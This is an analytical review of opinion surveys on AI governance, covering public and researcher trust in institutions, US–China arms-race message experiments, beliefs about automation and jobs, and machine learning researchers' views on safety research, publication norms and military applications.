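The contrast over the United Nations is more reliable. The public rated it at 1.06 and the researchers at 1.74, a difference of 0.68 ± 0.17. The public was asked about managing AI's development and use, which is close to what the researchers were asked, and both groups knew the organisation without a caption. Many of the researchers lived abroad, but that doesn't explain their higher trust, since those working in the United States rated the UN at 1.77.

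Filling in the "don't know" answers slightly narrowed both contrasts. It lowered Americans' average rating of the military from 1.59 to 1.56 and raised their average rating of the UN from 1.04 to 1.06.

### Why the comparison of companies is weaker

Zhang and colleagues compare the two groups in a single chart, which shows trust in "tech companies" as 1.33 for the public and 0.98 for the researchers. These figures are not directly comparable, because the public rated the phrase "tech companies", while the researchers' figure is an average over ten named firms, including three Chinese ones that they rated very low.

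A fairer comparison uses the five companies that both groups rated by name. With each company weighted equally, the researchers' average was 1.06, while the public's was 1.24 for developing AI and 1.16 for managing it. The researchers trusted these companies slightly less, but the gap is between 0.1 and 0.2 instead of 0.35. Nearly all of that gap comes from Amazon, Apple and Facebook, because the researchers rated Google and Microsoft at least as highly as the public did.

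Another problem with the chart is that some of the public's averages are too low. Where the public had answered both questions about an institution, the team combined the answers into one average, which cannot be lower than both of the separate figures. But Facebook's combined figure is 0.78, and its separate figures are 0.85 and 0.91. Amazon's combined figure, 1.22, is also below both of its separate figures, and Google's is no higher than the lower of its two. These errors make the public look less trusting of companies than it was, and the paper does not explain them.

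Whether researchers trusted Google more than the public did depends on which of the two questions put to the public is used, and neither matches the researchers' question exactly. The chart shows 1.20 for the public and 1.35 for the researchers, but the public rated Google 1.34 as a developer of AI.

The two groups gave OpenAI similar scores, 1.44 and 1.50, but this is weak evidence that they agreed, because they were rating different things. In June 2018 the public rated "a non-profit AI research organization", with OpenAI as the example, and judged it mostly from that caption. In March 2019 OpenAI announced that it would become a "capped-profit" company, a hybrid that could take investment and pay limited returns. The researchers rated OpenAI by name that autumn. Zhang and colleagues mention the change in a footnote.

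### Researchers who studied in China and in the United States

Researchers' trust in Chinese institutions varied greatly with where they had taken their first degree. The table gives the average ratings and, for individual institutions, the number of answers in brackets.

| Institution | First degree in the US | First degree in China |
|---|---|---|
| Three Chinese tech companies | 0.46 | 1.29 |
| Seven Western tech companies | 1.16 | 1.56 |
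| Chinese government | 0.14 (27) | 1.30 (14) |
| Chinese military | 0.27 (24) | 1.01 (16) |
| US government | 1.08 (23) | 1.00 (19) |
| US military | 0.92 (17) | 0.56 (15) |
| European Union | 1.64 (25) | 2.06 (16) |
| United Nations | 1.73 (22) | 1.85 (19) |

The groups are very small, but the difference in their trust of the Chinese government is more than three times its margin of error. The company averages are more reliable because they pool 440 ratings from 159 people.

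Researchers who had studied in China trusted Western companies more than Chinese ones, and they trusted Western companies more than US-educated researchers did, so simple loyalty to one's own side does not fit these figures. But their gap in trust between the two kinds of company was much smaller, at 0.27 points compared with 0.70 for researchers who had studied in the United States.

Part of this may be a general habit of giving higher ratings. Zhang and colleagues found that respondents with American first degrees gave ratings 0.36 points lower than those with Chinese ones, after allowing for which organisations people rated and for their gender and work. But the two groups rated the US government and the UN about equally, so the habit can't have applied to every organisation.

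Few respondents lived in China, so most of those who had studied there were probably working abroad. People who leave a country may trust its institutions less than those who stay.

### Did trust affect support for AI?

Zhang and Dafoe found that trust in institutions did not predict support for developing AI. In their regressions, the coefficients for trust in corporate, international and US government institutions were all between −0.03 and 0.02 on the five-point scale of support, which is effectively zero.

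The published details leave some doubt about whether these regressions tested the idea at all. The reported statistics imply a model with 79 predictors. The demographic groups in the paper translate into 19 variables. If the model also had three indicators for the type of institution a person was rating, and every combination of those indicators with the 19 variables, the total would be:

19 + 3 + (19 × 3) = 79

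A model like that would not include the trust ratings themselves. It would only compare support for AI between groups asked to rate different institutions, for example a company and a university. Because the survey assigned the institutions at random, the difference would have to be close to zero, however strongly trust and support were related.

The total would be the same if the three variables contained people's trust ratings, so it doesn't show whether they were ratings or indicators. But the paper calls universities and non-profits the "reference group", a phrase that fits indicators better. An analyst should be able to use the released data and code to find out which model Zhang and Dafoe ran.

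Later research suggests otherwise. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), a study of American attitudes to AI, cites 2023 work by Yang and colleagues that measured how much people trusted AI scientists to act responsibly. That trust was related to support for developing AI and to the belief that its benefits outweigh its risks. This doesn't show that trust causes support, since enthusiasm for AI could also lead people to trust those who build it.

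### Who should oversee advanced AI

Since 2025, researchers have asked more directly, in several surveys, who should control powerful AI systems. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 through a panel run by the research organisation RAND. They presented the results at the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI conference. Seventy-eight percent of respondents rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable systems at least 6 out of 10, and 48 percent rated it 10.

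Respondents then chose whom they would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" and "none of the above".

The most common single answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose another option, more than half picked one of the two partnerships. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion or preferring not to answer. This is plausible for some people, because the list had no "don't know" option. But people who distrust every institution on the list would naturally give the same answer, and a policymaker would need to know which group was larger.

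The popularity of multinational partnerships in 2025 seems at odds with the public's low rating of the UN in 2018. The question format may explain part of the difference, since people in 2018 rated a named organisation with a long record, while people in 2025 chose an abstract arrangement with no members, headquarters or history. Americans in 2018 also had more confidence in a CERN-like research organisation and the Partnership on AI than in the UN, which is compatible with the 2025 answers.

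People who were more concerned about oversight were more likely to support international control. Sargent and colleagues used a regression to compare each option with "none of the above". Each extra point in how important people rated monitoring was associated with about 23 percent higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership. Each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership in AI was associated with about 14 percent higher odds of choosing the US government and about 11 percent higher odds of choosing private firms.

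The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults in September and October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), international scientific organisations were the most popular choice to determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, followed by national regulators, independent scientific organisations and the companies themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* adds that regulators were a very close second, and that around half of adults favoured one of the two kinds of scientific organisation.

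In that survey, people who scored worst on a quiz about what AI can already do most often chose the tech companies, while those who scored best most often chose international scientific organisations. The questionnaire also asked respondents to consider risks such as human extinction. If those questions came first, they may have made people less willing to leave decisions to companies.

At least one recent poll has also found that Americans trust companies more than government with AI, as they did in 2018. In Fathom's *Insights Report 2025*, 56 percent of Americans trusted independent experts to govern AI, 50 percent trusted tech companies and 35 percent trusted the federal government. The 15-point gap between companies and government was the same as in 2018, although the questions differ too much to compare the levels of trust. Fathom also found that confidence in traditional institutions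 to govern AI had not improved between 2024 and autumn 2025.

People can distrust the government and still want it to make the rules for AI. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between pairs of invented proposals. The proposals' features vary at random, which makes it possible to measure how much each feature affects the choice. The survey covered 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, about 2,000 of them American. The proposals differed in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether the government or tech firms were in charge, and whether regulation was national or international.

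American respondents preferred proposals that put the government in charge to those that let firms regulate themselves. This does not contradict the 2018 survey, because people can trust a company to manage AI well without wanting it to write its own rules, and someone with little faith in either companies or the government may still prefer an outside regulator. The effect was modest, however. Across all seven countries, putting safety ahead of innovation raised the chance that people chose a proposal by 12 percentage points, about four times the effect of putting the government in charge.

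Other polls show that answers depend heavily on whether respondents have to choose between options. In a Gallup survey, 54 percent of Americans said the US government should create rules for private companies developing AI, and a similar share said companies should work together on a shared set of rules. When Fathom made people choose between shared decision-making and leaving decisions to companies, 53 percent chose shared decision-making and 35 percent chose companies.

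Americans are less settled on international control. Fathom found that they preferred international coordination on human-level AI to full American control by only 49 to 41 percent. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom favoured international regulation, Chinese respondents favoured national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. Across the 25 countries that Pew Research Center surveyed in 2025, more people trusted their own country and the EU to regulate AI than trusted the United States or China.

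## Experiments on the US–China arms race, job loss and the meaning of AI

In the 2018 public survey, Zhang and Dafoe tested whether short texts about an arms race with China could change Americans' views on AI policy. Three other experiments in the survey covered the quality of American and Chinese AI research, the effect of automation on jobs, and which products people think use AI.

### The arms-race experiment

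All 2,000 respondents first read that an "AI arms race" was beginning and that the United States and China were spending billions on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations and propaganda. A randomly chosen quarter read nothing more. The rest also read one of three other texts, all of which the Centre for the Governance of AI printed in full.

The nationalist text argued that the US government should invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo by a National Security Council official, which compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project. The Musk text warned that the two countries might rush to deploy military systems they could not control, risking accidents that could involve nuclear weapons. It ended with Elon Musk's statement that competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. The Hawking text opened with the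 same warning, word for word, but ended with the physicist Stephen Hawking's statement that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, or could do good if people managed it properly.

Respondents then rated two statements, in random order, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). One was that the US should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race". The other was that the US should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some of its advantages.

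The averages below follow from the published answers if each "don't know" counts as the overall average, which was Zhang and Dafoe's usual rule.

| Text | Respondents | Agree with military investment | Average | Agree with cooperation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further text | 510 | 49% | 0.61 | 49% | 0.55 |
| Nationalist | 505 | 48% | 0.54 | 46% | 0.46 |
| Musk | 493 | 46% | 0.45 | 50% | 0.61 |
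| Hawking | 492 | 50% | 0.60 | 51% | 0.60 |

Only the Musk text had a detectable effect, and only on military investment. Zhang and Dafoe write in the body of their report that it decreased agreement by 27 percent, but their summary says that it "slightly decreases support". Their appendix of additional results has no coefficient that would settle the matter. The published answers, however, reproduce the 27 percent as a relative fall in the average score:

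(0.613 − 0.446) / 0.613 = 0.27

The Musk text lowered average agreement only slightly, by about 0.17 points on a scale that spans four points. The share of people who agreed fell from 49 to 46 percent, while the share who disagreed rose from 14 to 20 percent.

A percentage fall means little on this scale because its zero is an arbitrary code for "neither agree nor disagree". If Zhang and Dafoe had numbered the same five answers from 1 to 5, the averages would have been 3.61 and 3.45, a fall of less than 5 percent.

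### How much the Musk result shows

The margin of error on the 0.17-point fall is about 0.14 before weighting, so the effect could be close to zero. Zhang and Dafoe also compared each of three texts with the control group on two statements, making six comparisons in all. Even if none of the texts had any effect, the chance of at least one difference this strong would be roughly 9 percent. In two other analyses, they used a stricter threshold to allow for multiple tests. The same correction for six tests would have made the Musk result non-significant.

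The result is harder to interpret because people who read the Hawking text saw the same warning about uncontrollable weapons and nuclear escalation, yet their support for military investment hardly differed from the control group's. Among everyone who read that warning, support was 0.09 points lower, with a margin of error of about 0.12. If the Musk effect is real, it probably came from his prediction of a world war, his reputation in 2018, or the absence of Hawking's more hopeful ending. Zhang and Dafoe could have tested these explanations separately by giving some respondents the warning without a quotation and others Musk's words without his name.

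The nationalist text did not raise support for military investment. Average support was 0.08 points lower than in the control group, which is within the margin of error. But the control group had also read that China was spending billions on military AI, so the nationalist text may have added little. A group that read nothing about an arms race would have shown whether the introduction itself had changed opinions.

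Zhang and Dafoe concluded that anyone who wants to warn the public about an arms race has to explain the trade-offs between policies. The experiment does not establish this, because none of the texts explained a trade-off. Zhang and Dafoe propose testing a message, perhaps an opinion article or a video, that tells people military investment would make cooperation less likely.

### Why people could support both policies

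The correlation between support for military investment and support for cooperation was −0.05, so people who favoured cooperation were about as likely as anyone else to favour military investment. A correlation of −1 would have meant that support for one policy always went with opposition to the other.

The two policies are compatible as the survey described them. Investment could mean more research money for universities as well as the armed forces, and cooperation could mean common safety standards. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly built nuclear weapons while negotiating limits on them. Some people may also see military strength as a way to get better terms from China.

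Some respondents may have agreed with both statements because of acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. This would raise the correlation between support for the two policies and could hide a negative correlation among the other respondents. Asking respondents to choose between the policies would have avoided this.

Zhang and Dafoe write that 29 percent of those who supported cooperation also supported military investment. With a correlation near zero between the two answers, that share should be about half. The 29 percent may instead be a share of all respondents, because about 27 percent of the whole sample would have supported both if the answers were unrelated among people with an opinion.

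The Centre for the Governance of AI also thought that readers of the Musk text were more likely to see the policies as mutually exclusive. It reported a correlation of −0.12 in that group, compared with −0.06 in the control group. With about 500 people in each group, chance could easily produce that difference.

The statement on military investment also covered many uses of AI. Someone might support AI for logistics but oppose weapons that choose their own targets. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) distinguishes between military applications because worries about lethal autonomous weapons may apply to only a small part of military AI. Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries for the study in January 2026.

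### Cooperation and each country's research

After the arms-race experiment, respondents estimated the chance that the United States and China could cooperate on three issues, chosen at random from five. The average estimates, again with "don't know" filled in, were:

| Issue | Chance of cooperation |
|---|---|
| Making AI safe and aligned with human values | 48% |
| Preventing AI cyber attacks | 45% |
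| Banning lethal autonomous weapons | 43% |
| Supporting people who lose their jobs to automation | 40% |
| Preventing surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties | 40% |

Each issue had at least 1,140 respondents, so the 8-point gap between the top and bottom of the list is too large to be due to chance. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of the Center for the Governance of AI's January 2019 report, calls the low figure for surveillance unsurprising because the two countries differ on human rights. The figure for displaced workers may be low because each government can support its own workers without the other's help.

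The ranking of the issues is more informative than the percentages, which are not precise forecasts. On every issue, the most common answer was "equally likely as unlikely", the middle of the seven options and a natural choice for someone with no idea how likely something is.

In a separate experiment, about half the sample rated American AI research against that of other industrialised countries, and the rest rated China's.

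| Rating | United States (988 people) | China (1,012 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Best in the world | 10% | 7% |
| Above average | 36% | 45% |
| Average | 26% | 17% |
| Below average | 5% | 4% |
| Don't know | 23% | 27% |

China's average was 0.08 points higher on a scale from 0 to 3, a small but statistically significant difference. Without the values filled in for "don't know" answers, the difference would have been about 0.11 points. However, slightly more people called the United States the best in the world.

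Zhang and Dafoe concluded that Americans underestimated both countries. In 2017, American institutions supplied 34 percent of presenters at a leading AI conference and Chinese institutions supplied 23 percent. The United States also had a larger share of the world's AI companies than China. Their case is stronger for the United States than for China, because if the United States led the world and China came second, "above average" was a correct answer for China, and respondents chose it most often.

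Pew Research Center has since asked Americans to compare the two countries directly. In June 2026, 36 percent thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12 percent thought the United States was, 18 percent thought they were equal and 33 percent were unsure (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). Answers also leaned towards China in 2018, but the questions differ too much to show whether the lean has grown.

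### Newer evidence on competition with China

More recent surveys have mostly asked about the race with China directly instead of randomly assigning messages about it. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reported that in spring 2025, 72 percent of Americans rated the importance of US leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership at 6 or more. People who knew more about AI rated American leadership as more important but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND inferred that this worry came from broader views of China.

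That may help to explain why short texts about AI had so little effect in 2018, since one paragraph is unlikely to change people's general attitudes to foreign policy. Lundgren and Tallberg similarly found that people who generally favoured international collaboration, even when it limited national sovereignty, were keener on international AI rules.

RAND's questions didn't mention any downside of staying ahead. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* made voters choose in April 2026, and most preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. In a Politico poll that September, people were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind, although 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). The results may differ because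 "stricter rules" sounds like a smaller sacrifice than slowing down.

Some evidence suggests that warnings about China do change opinions. America's New Majority Project, which polls Americans on political issues, reported that the threat of Chinese leadership "can soften support for restrictions" on AI development, though still only a minority supported rapid development. The nationalist text in the 2018 experiment could have made people less keen on regulation without changing their support for military spending, so the two findings do not directly conflict.

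Worry about China can also be a reason to cooperate. In Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), some conservative men feared that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. Like many respondents in 2018, they wanted both protection from China and an agreement with it.

### Will automation create more jobs than it destroys?

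Zhang and Dafoe also asked whether people agreed that "automation and AI will create more jobs than they will eliminate", and randomly varied the time horizon.

| Horizon | Respondents | Agree | Disagree | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None given | 484 | 27% | 49% | 24% |
| 10 years | 510 | 21% | 53% | 26% |
| 20 years | 497 | 22% | 52% | 26% |
| 50 years | 509 | 22% | 54% | 24% |

More people disagreed than agreed in every group, and the time horizon made no detectable difference. Zhang and Dafoe found this puzzling, because anyone who expects machines to take over more and more work should be gloomier about the distant future. They suggested that people might expect disruption in the next ten years, followed by recovery as institutions adapted.

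More simply, many respondents may have ignored the date and given their general opinion of automation, since each saw only one time horizon and had no prompt to compare 10 years with 50. The statement also measures the direction of the effect on jobs but not its size. Someone who expects a small net loss in 10 years and an enormous one in 50 would disagree with it at either horizon, as would someone who expects gains and losses to balance.

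The question updated one that the US National Science Foundation included in eight surveys between 1983 and 2003. The older version referred to "computers and factory automation". In 2018, about the same share of respondents disagreed as before, but the share who agreed had fallen by 12 percentage points since 2003 and the share who answered "don't know" had risen by 18.

Much of the fall in agreement may therefore reflect uncertainty rather than pessimism. If Zhang and Dafoe compared 2003 with the 2018 group whose question gave no time frame, then about 39 percent agreed in 2003 and 6 percent didn't know. Among people with an opinion, agreement would have fallen from about 41 to 35 percent, which is half the published drop.

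Even that smaller fall may not reflect a change in opinion. AI could affect a wider range of jobs than factory automation, so the new wording may have made people more doubtful. The Foundation interviewed people by telephone, while YouGov's respondents answered online. Zhang and Dafoe cite two studies in which online surveys produced more "don't know" answers and two in which they did not. Giving a random half of the 2018 sample the original wording would have measured the effect of the new phrase, though not the effect of moving online.

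### What people thought used AI

Before defining AI, Zhang and Dafoe asked roughly a quarter of respondents which of ten technologies used it. They asked the others the same question about automation, machine learning or robotics. The table shows the share who ticked each technology.

| Technology | AI | Automation | Machine learning | Robotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social robots | 64% | 64% | 59% | 62% |
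| Virtual assistants | 63% | 67% | 59% | 45% |
| Driverless cars and trucks | 56% | 68% | 53% | 60% |
| Smart speakers | 55% | 61% | 47% | 36% |
| Drones without a human controller | 53% | 65% | 49% | 58% |
| Industrial robots | 40% | 65% | 37% | 68% |
| Facebook photo tagging | 36% | 44% | 35% | 21% |
| Google Search | 36% | 52% | 45% | 22% |
| Google Translate | 29% | 45% | 33% | 20% |
| Netflix or Amazon recommendations | 28% | 45% | 38% | 18% |

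People associated AI most with machines that talk or move by themselves, and least with software that sorts, translates or recommends. The term used in the question made a statistically significant difference to the answers for every technology except social robots.

Zhang and Dafoe write that all ten technologies use AI or machine learning, and that most respondents assumed Google Search, Facebook photo tagging, Google Translate and online recommendations did not use AI. An unticked box is weak evidence that a respondent assumed this, because the question had no "don't know" option and some people were not paying attention. Even in the robotics group, about a third failed to tick "industrial robots". If a third of the AI group overlooked boxes in the same way, just over half of the rest would have ticked Google Search and Facebook photo tagging, and only about four in ten Google Translate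 or the recommendations.

Inattention can't explain the differences between the terms, though, because Zhang and Dafoe assigned the terms to respondents at random. Forty-five percent thought that Netflix or Amazon recommendations used automation, but only 28 percent thought they used AI. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that people may not have known how these services worked, or may have stopped regarding familiar technology as AI, which is known as the "AI effect". The AI effect should be strongest among regular users of each service, so comparing them with other people would help to separate these explanations.

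A 2018 poll that asked about "AI" without defining it would have measured opinions of robots and talking assistants more than opinions of the software that selected what people saw online.

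## What researchers said about safety research, publication and military work

In Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, 68 percent of the machine learning researchers thought AI safety should have a higher priority, 59 percent thought research institutions should discuss the possible harms of a paper before publishing it, and 58 percent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. Each figure depends on a definition or a follow-up question that people usually leave out when they quote it.

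### Two definitions of AI safety

Respondents rated how much AI safety should be prioritised "relative to today" on a five-point scale from "much less" to "much more". Only 3 percent had never heard of AI safety, and 15 percent chose "very familiar", the option for people who had worked on it.

About half of the researchers surveyed in 2016 wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Grace and colleagues reported 48 percent, while Zhang and colleagues reported 47 percent in their 2021 preprint and 49 percent in the journal version. On any of these figures, the share rose by about 20 points over the next three years.

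Zhang and colleagues wrote that their results "demonstrate significant growth" in the priority researchers gave to safety, but added that different definitions may explain the increase. The definitions differ a great deal, which undermines the claim of growth.

| | 2016 survey | 2019 survey |
|---|---|---|
| What counted as safety | Research aimed mainly at minimising AI's potential risks, beyond what work on capabilities already achieves | Making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operator's intentions |
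| What respondents were asked | How much society should prioritise AI safety research, compared with its current priority | How much AI safety should be prioritised, compared with today |

The 2016 definition of safety research excluded most ordinary engineering. Making a translation program more reliable in order to sell a better product counted as work on capabilities. The examples of safety research, which AI Impacts lists, included research on long-term existential risks, policy research on how to maximise AI's public benefits, and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification.

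The 2019 description covers much of what machine learning researchers already do. A robust system keeps working when its inputs change, and nearly everyone who builds a system wants it to do what its operator intended. So a researcher who thought talk of human extinction was science fiction could have answered "about the same" in 2016 and "more" in 2019 without changing their mind.

Zhang and colleagues changed the definition after consulting machine learning researchers who worked on safety. The new definition may well be better, but it means the 2019 answers can't be compared directly with those from 2016. Giving the old definition to a random half of the 2019 respondents would have shown how much of the rise came from the wording.

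### What happened when the old definition returned

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* is better evidence of a change in opinion because it repeated the 2016 survey's definition and question and again sampled authors from NeurIPS and ICML.

| How much society should prioritise safety research | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Much less | 5% | 2% |
| Less | 8% | 9% |
| About the same | 38% | 20% |
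| More | 35% | 35% |
| Much more | 14% | 33% |

With the same question wording, the share who wanted a higher priority for safety research rose from 49 to 69 percent. Nearly all of the change came from fewer respondents answering "about the same" and more answering "much more". The share who wanted a lower priority was already small in 2016 and hardly changed.

Opinion among conference authors shifted between 2016 and 2022, but nobody knows how much of the shift had happened by autumn 2019. If the shift was steady, about 60 percent would have wanted a higher priority for safety research under the old definition in 2019, and the new wording would account for the other 8 points. If most of the shift came after the release of GPT-3 in 2020, the new wording would account for nearly all of the difference between the 2016 and 2019 surveys.

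Even the 2022 result doesn't show that individuals changed their minds, because newcomers to the field with different views could have produced the whole rise. The people invited that year had published at the conferences in 2021, and many would have been students or working in other fields in 2016. AI Impacts also contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 surveys, so that it could compare the same people's answers over time. That comparison could show whether individuals changed their minds, at least among people willing to answer repeatedly.

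The share was almost the same in 2023, when Sandkühler and colleagues, who recruited from more venues, found that 70 percent of 1,329 researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. To test the wording, they gave some respondents a definition that included methods to find and reduce bias in AI models as an extra example. Answers to the two versions differed by only 0.03 standard deviations.

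This is mildly reassuring about the 2019 survey, since it suggests researchers don't read the list of examples very closely. But Zhang and colleagues replaced the definition itself, which is a much bigger change than adding one example.

The steady result of about 70 percent is also hard to interpret because all these questions are about priority relative to the present. If the field did more safety research in 2023 than in 2019, someone who answered "more" both times wanted a larger amount in 2023. Demand for safety research could therefore have risen even though the percentage stayed the same.

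### More safety research, at what cost?

Respondents could say that safety should have a higher priority without having to say what the field should do less of, or whether the money should come from work on capabilities.

Researchers were less enthusiastic when asked narrower questions. In 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts showed them the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable machine would pursue the goal its designers had specified, even if that goal left out things people care about. In 2023, 54 percent called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57 percent thought it harder than other problems in AI. But in 2022 only 27 percent thought it was more valuable to work on this problem at present than on others, while 40 percent thought it was less valuable. Most researchers in 2023 also did not think it was more valuable.

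A researcher could give these answers and still want more safety research. They may think that Russell's problem is real but too distant or vague to work on yet, and that the field should spend more on reliability or bias. The answers are a reason not to read the 68 percent in the 2019 survey as support for a particular research programme, especially one concerned with machines far more capable than people.

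Support for safety research does not imply a wish to slow AI down. Sandkühler and colleagues asked which rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Thirty-five percent chose a slower rate, 38 percent a faster one and 27 percent the current speed. Since 70 percent wanted more safety research, many of them must have chosen the current speed or a faster one.

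*Expert Survey* (2025) covers 105 areas of technical work on the reliability and security of AI, grouped into 20 categories, to help identify which research to prioritise. Researchers in industry, academia and civil society rated each area's importance and its tractability, meaning how much progress further work was likely to bring. Having both ratings is more useful to a funder than having one, because further work on an important problem may be unlikely to bring much progress.

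### What worries researchers now

In their 2024 survey at University College London, O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They let people answer in their own words and sorted 3,718 replies into categories by hand.

| Main worry | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
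| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3% |

O'Donovan and colleagues call the 3 percent figure for existential risk a corrective to AI safety's attention to speculative, long-term dangers. Sandkühler and colleagues, by contrast, found that 38 to 51 percent of researchers, depending on the question, put the chance of human extinction or a comparably bad outcome at 10 percent or more.

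The two results measure different things, though they sound contradictory. A person who thinks AI has a 10 percent chance of ending humanity might still name misinformation as their main worry, because it is already happening or because they feel they can do something about it. Someone who had never considered extinction might also write "10 percent" when a questionnaire asks for a number. The open question is better for learning what comes to mind unprompted, and the closed one for learning how people judge a risk once asked about it. Neither measures how much effort they think the risk deserves.

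The surveys agree on the near-term dangers. Sandkühler and colleagues asked how much concern 11 scenarios deserved. Respondents were most worried about the spread of false information, which 86 percent thought deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Seventy-three percent said the same about AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses.

Unlike the 2019 survey, though, the London one included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. Its respondents worked in 92 countries, and 77 percent were at universities or research organisations. Some respondents would have had little reason to think about "AI safety" as the 2019 questionnaire described it.

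Broader samples can still miss some researchers. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that the 2023 AI Impacts survey had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She had been invited to take part but ignored the email, as she usually does with requests from strangers. Researchers who study the harm AI already does might favor "safety" as much as anyone, or might reject the word because they associate it with speculation about extinction.

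Most researchers who worry about AI still think its benefits at least match its risks. In the London survey, 87 percent thought that the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks, and 9 percent thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics, the figures were 57 and 28 percent. Both groups nevertheless chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime most often from a list of harms. Britain's AI researchers answered much like those elsewhere, so the contrast with the public is probably not just a difference between countries.

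O'Donovan and colleagues describe two other surveys that touch on what researchers want done. In one, 77 percent of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over directly pursuing artificial general intelligence. In the other, Pew Research Center found that 1,013 AI experts shared the public's wish for more regulation, although they were more optimistic about the technology. Both groups differ from the conference authors surveyed in 2019.

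### Pre-publication review

The survey asked about publication while machine learning researchers were arguing over whether they should ever hold work back. They had generally treated openness as a virtue. The argument started in 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write fluent text, but at first released only a smaller version because it feared people would use the full model for "malicious purposes". It released the full model eight months later.

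Zhang and colleagues asked whether research institutions, including companies, governments and universities, should practise pre-publication review. They defined this as "a strong norm or policy" of holding informed, substantive and serious discussions about the ethical implications of publishing. Twenty percent of respondents strongly agreed and 39 percent somewhat agreed.

The definition requires only a discussion and gives nobody the power to stop a paper. An institution could hold a serious discussion every time and still publish everything. Someone who opposed OpenAI's decision on GPT-2 could support this kind of review. The 59 percent figure therefore doesn't show how many researchers would accept a committee that could delay or block their work.

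The word "review" could also mean anything from an hour's discussion among three colleagues to an assessment by an independent board with its own experts. These would differ greatly in cost and in how often they changed a decision. Separate questions about a discussion, a required written assessment and a power to block publication would have shown how strict a review researchers would support.

People who wanted AI safety to have a higher priority were more likely to support review, as were those familiar with the subject. But the overall majority is not firm, because most of the support was moderate, the question format encouraged agreement, and uneven response rates could have produced the majority.

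### What researchers should share

Zhang and colleagues also asked how openly researchers should share seven parts of their work. Each respondent saw three parts, chosen at random, and picked one of six levels:

- It doesn't matter.
- Sharing is completely up to the researchers.
- Sharing is preferable but not essential.
- Researchers should feel encouraged to share.
- Researchers need a very strong reason not to share.
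- Researchers must share every time.

Eighty-four percent said researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22 percent said they must always share the trained model, the finished program that others could run. At most about 225 people rated each part, so each figure has a margin of error of about 5 points. The difference is far too large to be due to chance.

Respondents supported sharing results and detailed descriptions of methods nearly as strongly as sharing high-level descriptions. They were less supportive of sharing code, training data and trained models, which other researchers often need to repeat an experiment. On average, respondents thought researchers should be encouraged but not required to share these. Academic and industry researchers gave similar answers, although companies have more obvious commercial reasons for secrecy.

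Most of the options left to the other 78 percent favour sharing trained models to some degree, and one requires a very strong reason not to share, so these respondents did not necessarily want to keep models private. The list also had no option for people who thought researchers should withhold something. A respondent who believed that releasing a dangerous model was wrong had to choose something like "it's completely up to the researchers", which is nearly the opposite view.

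Several motives could explain the lower figure for trained models. Respondents may have feared misuse, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. They may also have been thinking of patients whose records a hospital had used as training data, the burden of storing and documenting large files, or an employer who would never agree to publication. A follow-up question about reasons would have shown whether respondents were being cautious or avoiding inconvenience. The answers show only that researchers in 2019 had no general rule that everything must be public.

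A researcher with these views could also support pre-publication review. They could want every paper to describe its method and also want a discussion beforehand about whether to release the model. OpenAI did roughly this with GPT-2, publishing a paper at once but holding back the full model.

### Three kinds of military work

Zhang and colleagues asked about three military applications that had attracted public attention. Each respondent saw two of them and said how strongly they would support or oppose other researchers working on each one in the country where the respondent worked or studied, on a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

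| Application | Average answer | Strongly opposed | Opponents who would do nothing if their organisation took it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | −1.3 | 58% | under 1% |
| Surveillance tools for intelligence agencies | −0.3 | 20% | 3.5% |
| Military logistics | 0.5 | 6% | 7.5% |

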